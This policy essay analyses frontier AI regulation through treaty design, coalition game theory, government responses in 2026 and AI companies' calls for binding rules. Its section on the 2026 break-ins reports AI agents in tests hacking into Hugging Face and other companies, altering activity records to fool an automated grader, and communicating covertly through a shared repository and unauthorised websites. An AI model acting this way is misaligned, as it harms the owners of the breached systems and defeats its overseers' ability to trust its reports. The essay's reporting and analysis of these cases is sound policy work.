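Britain could make a second promise less risky by passing a frontier AI law that takes effect only when enough other countries have one. The laws in the EU, South Korea and the American states have no such condition. Most of the change in 2026 came from AI companies, which disclosed a series of alarming accidents and began asking for binding rules.

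### Promises that bind only when others join

A conditional commitment deals with the fear of acting alone. In the example of countries A and B, A gets −1 if it has strict rules and B has light ones. If A's strict rules apply only while B has them too, A gets 0 while it waits. B can no longer get 4 by keeping light rules while A has strict ones, so it has to choose between 0 with light rules and 3 with strict ones. The condition helps even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided A can tell whether B enforces its rules and can suspend its own if B stops.

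A treaty among many countries can be written to take effect only once enough of them have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. A government could therefore ratify early without restricting its own industry while most of the world carried on as before. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

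The threshold protected early members, but outsiders also needed a reason to join. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. A 1990 amendment extended the ban to exports, so a country that stayed out would lose more of its trade as others joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

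The Kyoto Protocol on climate change suggests that a participation threshold does little by itself. The treaty could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including rich countries responsible for at least 55 percent of all rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, but it had no trade measures against countries that stayed out. It took more than seven years to come into force, and the United States never joined.

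The Montreal Protocol also addressed an easier problem than frontier AI. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country did the same. The United States, the protocol's most important member, was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for frontier AI with any confidence.

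DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell substitutes, and it backed international limits a year before the Montreal Protocol. An AI developer barred from training a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell. This matters less if developers are only required to test models or report accidents, because they can still sell their models.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is also easier to detect. The chemicals come from factories and stay in the atmosphere long enough to measure. In 2018 scientists reported unexplained emissions of a banned chemical, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US energy official, argues that AI offers no similar way to detect cheating. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he points out that a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Anyone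 can also copy the finished model in seconds.

He adds that governments will be more tempted to break an agreement as AI becomes more important in war. Ozone-damaging chemicals never offered a comparable military advantage. A threshold based on each country's share of frontier development would also depend almost entirely on the United States and China. A hundred smaller members would do little to reassure either country about the other.

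### Agreements among a willing few

A treaty could require every country to join before it takes effect, so that no country can benefit without contributing. The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why it is hard to believe that the other countries would give up on cooperating if one stayed out.

Suppose there are ten similar countries. Each country that adopts strict rules gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1, but loses 4.5 by adopting them. A country that acts alone has a net loss of 3.5, while each country has a net gain of 5.5 if all ten act. If nine sign a treaty and the tenth refuses, the nine still gain 4.5 each by going ahead, so they are unlikely to abandon it. The tenth gains 9 without adopting the rules.

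Other members have the same reason to leave, until only five remain. Each of the five gains just 0.5. If one more left, the other four would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would get 0. All five prefer to stay. Changing the cost gives the following results.

| Cost of strict rules to each country | Countries in a stable treaty | Gain per member | Gain per country if all ten joined |
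|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In this model, every country joins a treaty only when cooperation achieves very little. Barrett showed in *Consensus Treaties* (2002) that governments can also get every country to join by asking less of each member. Self-enforcing agreements therefore tend either to have few members or to ask little of them. The New Delhi declaration on AI, which has more than 80 signatories and imposes no duties on them, is an extreme case of the second kind.

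Trade restrictions can change the result. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, which lowers each outsider's payoff by 0.5 per member. If the cost of strict rules is 4.5 and there are five members, a sixth country still prefers to stay out, because it would get 2.5 outside and 1.5 inside. With eight members, a ninth country would get 4 outside and 4.5 inside, so it joins, and then so does the tenth. A treaty that restricts trade with outsiders and takes effect once it has eight members can therefore end up with all ten.

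A coalition of middle powers, countries with some international influence but well behind the United States and China in AI, would rely mainly on access to its members' markets, because most of them have few frontier developers to restrain. Suppose a strict testing rule would cost a developer 5, and the developer's sales are worth 4 in the EU, 2 in Britain and 1 each in Canada and Australia. The developer would leave any one of those markets rather than comply, but it would comply to keep all four, which are worth 8 together.

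Governments have moved towards such a coalition, for instance through the 22-country declaration and Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, but they have not combined their markets in this way. The EU can enforce its current rules alone, and would need partners mainly for rules so strict that developers might leave Europe to avoid them.

Barrett's free-rider problem remains. A country outside the coalition would get the safer model too if developers made only one version, and it would avoid a quarrel with Washington, as British ministers reportedly hoped to.

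Leicht doubts that middle powers can lead. He thinks they know less about AI than the governments they want to constrain, and that Washington and Beijing may treat any proposal from them as a ploy to catch up. Britain's institute is a good answer to his first objection. The suspicion of a ploy is harder to dismiss when Germany's digital minister says openly that Europe needs to catch up. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), adds that worry about losing access to frontier technology has made middle powers less keen on strict rules.

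A small group of willing countries could also begin with just one, if that country leads in AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for American rules that later expand into international ones. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to steal or to train their own models on. If this is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by acting first than opponents of regulation fear. But the effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work, and it would weaken if they caught up.

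### The break-ins of 2026

An accident can make a danger that legislators considered remote seem immediate, and can give a leader a reason to overrule reluctant ministries. The accidents that AI companies have disclosed since July 2026 are a partial test of whether this happens with frontier AI.

During an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills, agents in separate test environments began to communicate through a shared software repository. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, describes how the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers and then altered records of their activity to trick the automated grader. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of Modal Labs, another technology company.

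Anthropic announced in July that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests, and disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. That spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* in The Business Times. Reuters had also reported by 9 September that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate without permission.

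The table shows how governments responded. The three months run from the first disclosure in July, except for Germany (from September) and Australia (from the intrusion in June).

| Government | First three months | Later, to early December |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Two House bills; an incident channel with China; the voluntary White House Accord; the Super Intelligence Force | No binding rule |
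| California | Two laws on AI auditors, signed on 9 September | No further frontier law identified |
| European Union | Safety questions to developers; von der Leyen's call for pacing | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents; no new duties |
| Germany | Took part in an EU ministers' meeting that called for a global safety pact | – |
| Australia | Still among the countries taking a wait-and-see approach | Plan for binding standards, announced on 10 November |

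Some of these steps would probably have happened anyway. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had published most of its ideas in June, before the Hugging Face breach, and California's legislators had introduced both audit bills in 2025. The California laws are also modest. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that one requires a state agency to set criteria for independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire them. The other sets up a register of auditors by 2029.

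The incident channel and Australia's plan are more plausibly responses to the break-ins, because both deal with the kind of accident that had just happened. But both still lacked the domestic law they needed. Governments mostly took steps that leaders could take by themselves, and the break-ins led to no new duty on frontier developers within three months.

This is less than Wilkinson and colleagues hope a crisis would produce, but the break-ins were also less serious than the crises they have in mind. They argue that binding international coordination on frontier AI is close to impossible under present conditions, but that a crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging, forcing quick decisions and weakening vetoes. Their examples include the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks, and the 1986 Chernobyl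 nuclear accident.

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets duties for how countries run their power plants, only in 1994. The channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the first convention, although it is much less formal. A quick agreement on warnings is therefore not strong evidence that duties on developers will soon follow.

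Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis doesn't always produce good rules. In their account, the result depends on whether people see the event as a shared crisis and accept someone's authority to respond, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The break-ins met few of these conditions. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September. Several offices in Washington also still wanted to lead.

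They therefore recommend drafting treaty texts in advance and giving AI security institutes a formal role in a crisis, with set conditions for triggering it. The US government's actions in June support the case for preparation. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, reports that after the government took Fable off the market, OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Yet nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get a model approved.

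Repeated small shocks could also make people less responsive. Leicht argues that a "wake-up call" becomes less likely as policymakers get used to progress in AI. If companies report break-ins every few weeks, legislators may come to see them as a normal consequence of the technology.

### What AI companies began to ask for

The accidents had a clearer effect on the industry's demands. Companies' opposition is one domestic obstacle to regulation, so a change in their position could make it easier for legislators to act.

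In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop methods for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but doesn't ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Fortune (2026) adds that these methods would have to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The employees were describing a stag hunt, in which they wanted governments to make it possible for companies to slow down together.

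Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face breach that the company had paused its training and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026) set out the company's case in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

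OpenAI called for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. The rules would cover only the few companies building the most capable models and would not restrict models that anyone can download. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls this a reversal and reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the California bills it now endorsed. OpenAI's concern had not stopped it from releasing a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, a week before the announcement.

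Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block models in June. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps:

- Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries coordinate their standards and the pace of progress.
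- Democracies try to reach agreements with China and other authoritarian states, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. The second step needs the US government to waive competition law, because rivals that agree to limit their progress could otherwise break it. Amodei also wrote that the most effective way to slow development was regulation covering every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate.

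His second essay, published on 30 November, gives five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before training, internal use and release.
- Government bodies or approved third parties test and audit models, and officials can stop one that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators get access similar to employees'.
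- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- Models that reach certain capabilities have to meet matching safety and security standards.

Anthropic also said it had postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January 2027. It said it would try out a waiting period of its own, but for only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. He may still be sincere, because a company that fears losing ground by waiting alone would ask for a longer delay for everyone than it accepts for itself. But a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little might do the same.

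These appeals had not produced a federal law by early December. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given Beijing grounds for that reading, since he also wanted tighter chip controls to widen the American lead.

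In the veto-player example, the president would accept only a very mild law. If companies drop their objections but he doesn't change his mind, the strictest law that can pass stays the same. Industry support can still help pass provisions he objects to less. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks incident reports to Congress, whistleblower protections and emergency shutdown powers might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Congress could also add AI rules to bills it has to pass anyway.

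### Do the companies want rules that suit them?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *The American Conservative* makes this case against Amodei, arguing that heavy duties would crush new companies that can't afford them, while Anthropic could easily pay. It also questions the independence of the evaluators he favours. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points to funding from an organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

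The companies' proposals don't fit the simplest version of this suspicion. OpenAI wanted to exempt smaller developers and open models, but a company trying to shut out newcomers would want the rules to cover them. Amodei's second essay also takes two positions that would not make things easier for Anthropic. It says that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Zvi agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he criticises much of the rest of Amodei's essay.

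A more plausible worry is that companies will support strict principles and then weaken the details. Amodei's essay sets "unacceptable risk" as the standard for blocking a model, but Anthropic's draft federal bill sets a higher one, which requires convincing a judge of a near-term catastrophic risk. Zvi reports that evaluators were promised employee-like access but have not received everything that implied, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a safety document for California's law and kept a separate policy of its own.

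OpenAI has been inconsistent about who should make the rules. The company backed state bills while its president helped fund a political group that campaigns for federal law to override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Its public support for regulation is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a particular bill.

An industry's request for regulation can be reasonable even when it is self-interested. *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, in the Hindustan Times, recounts that American airlines asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because frequent fatal accidents were holding back their business, and that Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. AI companies might also benefit from rules that make customers trust their products. Legislators can use the companies' support to get a bill started,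 but they need advice from others on who checks that companies comply and what happens when they don't.

### Is it too early, or impossible, to regulate development?

Some sceptics think the remedies fail because governments are trying to agree too soon. Leicht's example is the naval arms race that continued after the First World War, although it was ruinously expensive and the allies had good reason to stop. It ended with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. He expects AI agreements to come the same way, in response to a burden that leaders already feel.

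He therefore advises governments to have short, separate proposals ready for a crisis meeting, so that leaders can accept one without accepting the rest. He also warns against improvising, because the leaders who wrote the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 sidelined expert advice and made mistakes that destabilised Europe.

The record since July supports his view of what governments could agree on internationally. But the Montreal Protocol is evidence against a general rule that agreements must wait until the damage has happened. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that the chemicals caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They began with partial cuts and deepened them as the evidence improved.

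The EU's AI Act is also a problem for Leicht's argument. He uses it to show how early bargains fail when a technology changes, but legislators revised the law and passed it anyway. Early rules can survive a change in the technology if someone has the power to update them, and that is easier to arrange within the EU than between the US and China.

Koonin's objection would remain even after a crisis. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI, for example in hiring or medicine, but thinks they can't control the development of more capable models worldwide. He argues that development is hard to detect and offers a military advantage, and that too many people, from cancer doctors to farmers, benefit from progress for any government to hold it back for long. He adds that a company that disliked its regulators could move abroad or publish its models.

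Koonin's argument is strongest against a worldwide limit on capabilities. As The New Indian Express points out, the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests left out underground ones, which other countries couldn't reliably detect. An agreement on AI might likewise have to cover only what outsiders can see. Koonin favours narrow bans on AI designed to develop biological or chemical weapons, or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on military AI is similarly narrow but has no known means of verification.

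The argument is weaker when applied to the few companies at the frontier. Koonin's claim that a determined developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account applies to building a capable model, not a leading one. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Companies that depend on so much equipment can't easily disappear. The EU already imposes duties on their development work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed in California under that state's law.

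Koonin would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and accidents, and to give a government body access to those records. Officials would be in continuous contact with the companies and could require them to fix a problem before it became a crisis. Even this sceptic's proposals go further than American federal law did in December 2026.
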